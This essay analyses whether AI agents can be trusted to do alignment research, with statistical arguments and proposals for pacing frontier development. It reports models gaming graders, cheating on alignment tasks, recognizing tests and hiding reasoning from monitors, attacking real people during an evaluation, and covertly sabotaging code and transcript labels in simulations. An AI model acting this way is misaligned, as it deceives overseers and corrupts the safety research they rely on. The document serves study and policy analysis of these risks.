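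Suppose instead that there is an 80 percent chance that the whole workforce is trustworthy and a 20 percent chance that none of it is. The average is still 1.6 million usable researcher-years, but the developer will get either 2 million or nothing. If alignment needs 1 million, the developer would have more than enough with scattered errors, but shared errors create a 20 percent chance of failure that doubling the workforce wouldn't reduce.

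A standard result in statistics covers the cases in between, where copies share some errors but not others:

independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If each copy's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ, the average of n copies has variance σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Adding copies shrinks (1 − ρ)/n towards zero but does not change ρ, so averaging any number of copies reduces the variance no more than averaging 1/ρ independent copies would. With a correlation of 0.3, 100,000 copies are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

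| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 copies | Worth of 1,000 copies | Worth of 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true figure surely varies by question. Human experts share errors too, since they read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. But even with a correlation of 0.01, 100,000 copies provide only as much information as about 100 independent opinions.

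Using different models helps more than adding copies. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.3 between copies of the same model and 0.1 between copies of different models. A workforce of 20,000 copies of each of five models would be worth 7.1 independent opinions, about twice as many as 100,000 copies of one model. The gain would be smaller if developers had trained the five models on similar text in similar ways.

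The formula applies when people combine judgments, such as estimates of how dangerous a model is. It matters less in a search where one right answer is enough and people can recognize it, as with the proof about fluid flow that OpenAI's 10,000 agents found.

Review is a harder case. Suppose an AI reviewer overlooks 10 percent of serious flaws. If reviewers erred independently, three together would overlook one flaw in 1,000. But if half of those oversights come from a blind spot that every copy of the AI shares, even 100,000 reviewers will overlook 5 percent.

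### When more labor makes things worse

A larger workforce can also do harm if the measure of success is flawed, because more agents will find more ways to satisfy it without making models safer. Suppose agents propose 100,000 training methods, of which one in 1,000 makes models safer. The developer's test passes every method that works and 1 percent of those that don't. About 1,100 methods pass, and 91 percent of them are useless. With ten times as many agents, 91 percent of the passing methods would still be useless, and the highest-scoring method might well be the one that exploits the test best. A better test would help far more than additional agents.

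If the shared flaw is misalignment, the labor may do more harm than good. Scheming agents could persuade the developer to deploy a dangerous successor it would otherwise have held back. They could also corrupt the data or code used to train that successor. As the agents did more of the work, fewer people would understand it well enough to notice.

Whether to use such labor then depends on the odds of scheming and on how the possible harm compares with the possible benefit. If p is the chance that the workforce is scheming, the labor is worth using only if

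harm if it is scheming ÷ benefit if it is not < (1 − p) ÷ p

Greenblatt guesses 15 to 25 percent for an AI at handover, which puts the limit on the ratio of harm to benefit between 5.7 and 3. If a false assurance of safety would do ten times as much harm as real research would do good, the developer should refuse the labor even at 15 percent. If harm and benefit both grow in proportion to the workforce, the decision doesn't depend on its size, because more labor increases the possible gain and loss without making the gain more likely.

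The harm from untrustworthy safety research by AI agents depends on what the developer would have done without it. Such research does little harm if the developer would have trained the successor anyway, with no safety research at all, but it could do a great deal if it persuades a developer to continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

### Anthropic's account of its own models

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats the undermining of safety research as a path to catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the eight paths the report covers. In one, an AI withholds effort across safety research generally, and in another it undermines particular projects. Another path is poisoning the training data of future models.

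Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The estimate relies heavily on the claim that current models have no strong "covert capabilities", meaning they couldn't deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

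Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so, and he would call the overall risk "medium". If a model deliberately withholds effort, he expects people to find out over time. Poor work from an unmotivated model is harder to catch, and he believes some of that already happens. It would make the labor less valuable, even though it doesn't clearly count as scheming, gaming or honest error.

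Anthropic found no withheld effort, overt malice or long-term strategic deception when it monitored a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. But it also ranked Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. As models get better at both, they could hide more from monitoring, so finding no misbehavior becomes weaker evidence that they can be trusted.

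Anthropic has also missed serious problems. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. AI monitors now screen much of the models' internal work, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying records a week. The filter that selects those records reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also removes most genuine cases of two kinds of problem.

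Outside reviewers can find weaknesses that a company overlooks. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the argument about automated research in its February risk report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so.

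The report also shows how close models are to doing the researchers' jobs. Anthropic gave models problems its staff had already solved, excluding those that Claude Mythos Preview solved reliably, and measured how often the models found the underlying cause. Its strongest internal model, Model 2, succeeded on 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in ability, so tests like this one matter more.

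For now, people still do enough of the work to have a chance of noticing when something is wrong. That protection will weaken as models approach the 85 percent mark. It seems to have weakened already for code, where Mowshowitz infers from the report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal reviews.

### Cheating, and behavior in tests

Even a low rate of cheating would matter in a workforce as large as the estimates assume. When Chen and colleagues had agents develop alignment methods, AI reviewers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or about 2.4 percent. If each researcher-year produced one paper and cheating occurred at the same rate, 2 million researcher-years would yield about 49,000 papers involving cheating. A team of 1,000 people, each checking one paper a week, would come across only about 630 of them in six months. The rate in one experiment may not carry over to other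 research, and measured rates can be too low. When AISI counted cheating in its own evaluations in July, it treated the results as lower bounds because its AI monitor could miss some cases.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that a model can learn to game its graders without becoming more broadly misaligned. Mowshowitz recounts that researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores. The model then cheated in many new settings where it could tell it was being graded. It cheated much less when researchers told it that a task was a test for cheating, apparently because the test now rewarded honesty. It still looked well behaved where nothing suggested it was being graded. Such a model could do good work on some tasks and worthless work on others without having a hidden plan.

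Models that recognize tests make all this evidence harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An AI's behavior when it suspects a test is weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't, although the suspicion alone doesn't mean that the model was pretending. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than expected.

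A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behavior worse. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. An automated safety researcher that reasoned this way might treat a real experiment on a dangerous model as an exercise.

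Other simulations come closer to sabotage of safety research. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe cases in which frontier models covertly changed code or mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. Labeling transcripts is routine safety work, and developers may train later models on the labels. The scenarios were staged and high-stakes, so they show that models can behave this way but not how often they would.

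### Can AI solve alignment before it becomes dangerous?

A fundamental objection to relying on AI for alignment research is that an AI good enough to solve the problem would already be dangerous. To align a superintelligence, it would have to make original discoveries, plan over long periods, and understand minds, computer security and its own situation. An AI would need much the same abilities to deceive its developers and take power. People would therefore have to trust the AI before they had the research needed to judge whether it was safe to do so.

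One version of this view, which Carlsmith calls "if science then scheming", holds that any AI that does serious science as well as top human scientists will scheme by default. Such an AI would reflect on what it really wants and find that this conflicts with what people want.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a remark that Carlsmith quotes, argues that people would find it harder to judge arguments from AIs than from other people, because the AIs would have alien minds and might be lying. For ten years, people interested in alignment argued over whether to believe Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another well-known researcher. Nobody could settle who was right, even though both were human and, Yudkowsky says, honest.

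Defenders of automated alignment reply that the first AIs to do this research don't need to solve the whole problem. An AI only somewhat better than human researchers could help people align a slightly stronger successor, which would help with the next one. Ordinary training, testing and monitoring might be enough for the first AI in this chain. Aligning that AI can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could also do the research. Carlsmith expects it to be much easier. He thinks current models probably aren't scheming, and that if AIs able to do expert research arrive soon, the first ones may resemble current models. Many research tasks are also short, so the AIs that do them may not need long-term goals.

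The evidence from 2026 counts against the strongest version of "if science then scheming". AI has solved famous problems in mathematics, and agents have outperformed experienced safety researchers on several well-defined alignment problems. Developers have found cheating, recklessness and simulated sabotage, but no model with a stable secret plan to take power. Either the ability to do science at this level doesn't lead to scheming, or the scheming has gone undetected.

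How reassuring this should be depends on how well monitoring detects scheming. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent belief that an AI able to do serious science is scheming. If monitoring would expose a schemer half the time, finding no scheming lowers that belief to 33 percent. If it would expose a schemer only a tenth of the time, the belief falls only to 47 percent. The clean record is weaker evidence against scheming if models become harder to monitor, as AISI reports.

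A pessimist can also say that mathematicians gave the agents an exact problem, and that inventing a theory of alignment requires more independence. That distinction is reasonable, but it limits the objection to open-ended research. Much experimental alignment research consists of fairly well-defined projects, and people could use AI for those even if the AI needed for theory were too dangerous.

The defenders' chain also has a weakness, because every generation of AI must successfully align the next. If each has a 95 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that ten steps in a row succeed is 60 percent. At 99 percent per step, it is 90 percent. The chance would be higher if later AIs repair their predecessors' mistakes, as an AI that shares its developers' aims would try to do, and lower if early mistakes make later ones more likely. For example, an AI with subtly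 wrong goals might pass them on and regard the result as a success.

Success with one generation is also weak evidence about problems that first appear in the next. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it in April, clarifying that its discussion of risk concerned failures similar to those it had identified in Claude Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. The chain is safest when each AI is only slightly stronger than the one before and people have time to study it. In a fast takeoff, each AI may be much stronger than the last, and people may have little time to study it.

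Neither argument is conclusive. Some useful AI researchers may not be schemers, but ordinary methods may stop working once people can no longer check the results. Whether to use AI labor may depend on the kind of research. If an AI might be scheming, Carlsmith would consider using it only as a frightening and temporary measure. People would have to check its work strictly, get it to make a real effort, and prevent it from doing harm. That could be possible for experiments and proofs, but he is less optimistic about conceptual research, where people have to rely much more on the AI's honesty.

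Untrusted labor is most useful for finding danger. If an agent shows that a model will sabotage its successor, people can repeat the experiment to check the result, even if they don't trust the agent. If 100,000 agents report that they found nothing, the value of the report depends on whether they really looked and would have recognized a problem. A developer may therefore be able to stop based on AI researchers' findings long before it can trust their assurances that it is safe to continue.

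## What slowing development adds

Slowing development adds safety labor when it slows capability research more than safety research. But a slower takeoff can also include less safety labor. If a developer switched off half the chips that run its AI researchers, the growth law implies that the takeoff would last 41 percent longer but include 29 percent less safety labor. A smaller workforce duplicates less work, so halving it would less than double the length of the takeoff.

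### Where the extra labor comes from

Most of the gain from a pause comes from moving capability researchers to safety. Two months into the three-month example, software has improved a hundredfold and the AI workforce is equivalent to about 95 million people. If the developer stops capability research for a month but leaves safety's share at 5 percent, the month adds about 400,000 researcher-years of safety work. If the developer moves the whole workforce to safety, the month adds 7.9 million researcher-years, more than five times the total for the entire takeoff without a pause.

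A developer also keeps gaining chips during a delay. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a developer running a year late has four times as many chips at each level of capability as it would have had at full speed. It can then do the same capability research with one eighth of its chips instead of half. If customers keep their usual 45 percent, 42.5 percent is left for safety, which is 34 times the computing power that the usual 5 percent would have provided at the same level of capability a year earlier.

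This assumes developers keep buying chips at the same rate. They have committed to many purchases years in advance, but Gan accepts that a developer with no use for the freed chips would eventually build less.

Some safety work needs calendar time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that time still matters even if AIs do all the alignment research. An AI that thinks at 40 times human speed does only 3.3 years' worth of serial thinking in a month.

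### How long a lead lasts

A developer can pause only for as long as it is ahead of its rivals, unless they also stop. Greenblatt's 2025 post on Plans A, B, C and D sorts scenarios by the amount of political will. Plan A is an international agreement that provides about ten years. In Plan B, the US government helps secure one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of one to nine months for safety, and in Plan D it uses almost none of its lead for safety.

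The table shows how much safety research these periods would provide in the three-month example if every AI researcher moved to safety, each worked at 30 times human speed, and neither chips nor software improved during the pause.

| Length of pause | Serial years per AI | Researcher-years, pausing at the start | Researcher-years, pausing after a hundredfold gain in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month (short end of Plan C) | 2.5 | 79,000 | 7.9 million |
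| 9 months (long end of Plan C) | 22.5 | 710,000 | 71 million |
| 3 years (long end of Plan B) | 90 | 2.8 million | 280 million |
| 10 years (Plan A) | 300 | 9.5 million | 950 million |

Pausing late rather than early gives a company a hundred times as many researcher-years but no more serial years. A company with a one-month lead therefore gets far fewer than the 20 serial years in Greenblatt's estimate, no matter when it pauses.

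*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan in which companies that take alignment seriously might use a short lead to pause together when they are close to superintelligence and study alignment using their strongest AIs. They would release a superintelligence just before less careful rivals overtake them. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan if nobody can get a global pause. The strongest AIs are also the ones people have least reason to trust, so the large numbers in the last column are the most doubtful.

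### Four ways to pace the frontier

IFP reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, describes four tentative options that the United States could adopt alone.

| Option | Example | Weakness |
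|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies could prepare training data in advance |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for published safety research | Most of the added time comes at low capability |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
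| Limit on risk | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Relies on assessors' judgment, which companies will try to influence |

The group would start with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, then move to either the minimum shares or the older models. It recommends pacing aggressively from roughly the Automated Coder milestone onward. Under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used the computing power reserved for safety on capability research would therefore pay for work that all its competitors could copy. Auditors wouldn't have to decide which projects are really about safety.

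In August the group considered the risk limit the ideal. In its worked example, the group assumes that a full-speed takeoff, from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. It estimates that a risk limit could cut this to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Independent assessors would judge each company's safety case, which is its argument that its plans are safe enough. With three companies, a 40 percent total over 18 months works out to slightly under 1 percent per company per month.

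Limiting capability research to a fixed share of computing power would mostly delay development before the most dangerous stage. In Gan's scenario, cutting that share from 50 to 7.7 percent lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30, but about 11 of the 12 extra months come while AI is still in the lower half of the capability range. The upper half, which carries three quarters of the danger, takes just under four months instead of three. A risk limit would put more of the delay in the upper half.

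By December, however, the group had turned against safety cases as a near-term way to pace AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) instead favors capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, and pausing that research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers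 used the time to advance alignment.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

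*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try this with a 14-day wait.

Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model:

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
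|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These figures are medians of wide distributions and assume the wait applies throughout the takeoff. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. A company can therefore announce a delay of weeks that gives safety researchers almost no extra time.

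The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he optimistically assumes that six more generations of models remain once AI is improving itself. Even if each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the six waits would add only 12 weeks.

### What a month of safety research buys

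The proposals trade time for safety, so they depend on how much danger a month of research removes. Gan's two papers model this trade using the AI Futures Project's worked example. Danger in the models has two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it adds up for as long as the model exists. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model, and it depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

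danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

At the usual 5 percent safety share, S grows by 0.086 a month, which gives the 8.3 percent monthly reduction in later danger. If safety gets a different share, s, the learning rate changes by a factor of

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s ÷ 0.05)

The first 0.5 is the half of normal learning that needs no dedicated computing power. The rest has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the computing power only doubles this part.

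| Safety share | Learning rate compared with usual | Later danger removed per month | Months to halve later danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0.5 | 4 percent | 16 |
| 5 percent | 1 | 8 percent | 8 |
| 15 percent | 1.4 | 11 percent | 5.9 |
| 25 percent | 1.6 | 13 percent | 5 |
| 100 percent | 2.7 | 21 percent | 2.9 |

Under this formula, time matters more than computing power. A developer that raises safety's share from 5 to 25 percent learns in ten months what would otherwise take sixteen. If Gan's formula is roughly right, the enormous number of researcher-years a pause makes possible would produce much less protection than one would expect from the number alone.

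### Safety without delay

A developer can reduce the danger without delaying any capability by moving computing power from customers to safety research. Gan raises safety research's share of computing power to about 15 percent this way and leaves capability research at 50 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received from AI services during the takeoff, about two months' worth.

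Making the same sacrifice early cuts the probability to 51 percent. Safety research then starts with more than a third of all computing power, and its share falls back to 5 percent by the time capability reaches the middle of its range. Acting early protects against more of the danger and takes less away from customers, because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

At this level of sacrifice, slowing capability research as well would lower the probability by less than one further percentage point. Delay helps more when society is willing to give up more. If customers lose 69 percent of the value of their services during the takeoff, taking computing power only from customers brings the probability to 30 percent. A rule that also slows capability research brings it to 21 percent, with a delay of less than three months.

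That result assumes that when the takeoff ends, customers can immediately use the chips that capability research no longer needs, so they lose a lot if it ends late. If they can't use those chips, they lose less from a delay, and the best rule Gan found slows research by about five months and reaches 14.5 percent.

### Learning first

Gan's other paper examines whether a regulator can promise to limit both danger and delay. The danger limit allows a catastrophe risk of about 4.8 percent a month across the three companies. Development at full speed would exceed this limit after 13 months. The delay limit is 12 months, so the takeoff may take up to 30 months.

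Even with every chip in safety research, learning enough for the final model to meet the danger limit takes at least 17.2 months, whatever the order of the work. This fits within 30 months, but if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no policy can keep both promises.

The 17.2 months leave no chips for capability research, so a real plan has to leave some. Gan proposes "learn-then-replay", in which the developer pauses capability research for up to a year and puts all its computing power into safety. It then repeats the full-speed development path a year late. Because it has four times as many chips by then, this takes only one eighth of them, and the rest can still be used for safety research.

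With a full year of learning, this plan fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the probability of catastrophe over the takeoff is 8 percent. Safety research gets nearly 80 times as much computing power as it would at full speed. But at the productivity Gan assumes, it would produce only about 4.4 times as much knowledge, because learning in the model depends on the share of chips used for safety research rather than the number of chips.

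Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which Gan counts as a loss of 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of learning are enough, and the cheapest version loses 4.1 percent of that value. Any company would struggle to survive 30 months without sales, so the more expensive version is better understood as a test of what is possible than as a business plan.

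### The assumptions behind the numbers

None of these probabilities is evidence that pacing works. The 75 and 40 percent figures are both judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan interpreted the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, then calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce it, which gave the 8.3 percent a month. The model's result that time is valuable therefore follows from its assumption that a year's pause nearly halves the risk.

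The table shows how the probability of catastrophe after the same 12-month pause changes with different values in Gan's equation, if safety research stays at its usual 5 percent share.

| Productivity of safety research | If the risk at full speed is 75 percent | If the risk at full speed is 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Twice what Gan assumes | 17 percent | 4 percent |
| As Gan assumes | 40 percent | 10 percent |
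| Half | 57 percent | 16 percent |
| A tenth | 72 percent | 23 percent |
| None | 76 percent | just over 25 percent |

If safety research achieves nothing, the pause makes matters slightly worse, because the existing model stays in use for another year.

Many people would start from a lower risk. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The early safety spending that customers pay for lowers a 25 percent risk at full speed to 14 percent, and a 5 percent risk to 2.6 percent. The risk falls by roughly half in each case, but the same sacrifice that removes 24 percentage points of risk in the pessimistic case removes only about 2.4 when the starting risk is 5 percent.

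### Rivals

The most common objection to slowing down is that others won't. Amodei used to make this objection. Earlier in 2026, he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* quotes this passage and replies that whether countries can cooperate may be as hard to predict as whether alignment will succeed, so confidence about either seems misplaced.

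The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months in raw capability. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. The United States could pause for most of that year and speed up again if China came close. It could also use the time to improve security, since racing ahead gains little if China can steal the strongest American models soon after they are built.

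This reply supports a pause of months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

Chips accumulate during a long agreement, and if it collapses, everyone can use them at once. In Gan's model, a developer that returns half its computing power to capability research after a year's pause completes the takeoff in about 11 months, instead of the 18 it would otherwise have taken. A failed pause could therefore lead to a faster takeoff than the one it postponed, though people would have an extra year of safety research to draw on. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international agreement is meant to deter a breakout by letting the parties destroy one another's computing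 power.

### More time with dangerous models

A pause stops people from building models more dangerous than the ones they have, but it prolongs the danger from existing models. At the start of the takeoff in Gan's scenario, an extra month with the first model carries a risk of only about 0.2 percent. Just before the end of a full-speed takeoff, an extra month with the current model would carry a risk of more than 40 percent.

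This is a serious problem for plans to use a lead at the last moment. Waiting is most dangerous when AI labor is most abundant. A developer could withdraw its strongest model and pause with a weaker one, as the AI Futures Project recommends when a company catches a model in serious misconduct. That would reduce the danger, but the developer would lose the labor that made a late pause attractive. The best time to pause is probably somewhat earlier than a count of researcher-years suggests, when the AIs are useful but people can still control them.

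Gan's results also show that the objection holds if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as assumed. In that case, computing power taken from capability research reduces danger less than the same amount taken from customers, because the added exposure from the slowdown outweighs the benefit of the extra time to learn.

### Lost benefits

Every month of delay also postpones the benefits of better AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented, and Gan's index of customer services doesn't include them.

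Pacing need not take existing AI away from anyone, however. Under the AI Futures Project's minimum shares, customers would get at least 70 percent of computing power, compared with the 45 percent Gan assumes at full speed. Doctors and scientists would have more access to current models but wait longer for better ones. Someone who accepts the 75 percent figure for the risk should readily agree to a year's delay, while someone who puts the risk at 1 percent could reasonably refuse it.

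### Whether pacing is needed at all

AI research may not accelerate enough to need slowing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considers it less clear how much this automation would speed up capabilities. If the need for experiments or chips limits progress, safety researchers may get extra years without a law to slow development.

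Some forms of pacing slow research very little if AI is not accelerating it. Requiring companies to use older models for AI research has a large effect only if newer models would have made the research much faster. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that even people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion could accept this rule. A fixed minimum for customers, by contrast, slows research whether or not AI is accelerating it.

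Governments can also prepare before they decide whether to slow development. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with a trial in which companies put 5 to 20 percent of their computing power into published safety research, and IFP wants the United States and China to prepare ways to verify an agreement. If the acceleration comes within months, as several forecasters now expect, governments won't have time to develop audits after it starts. If it never comes, the preparations will have used some computing power and some money for auditors' salaries.
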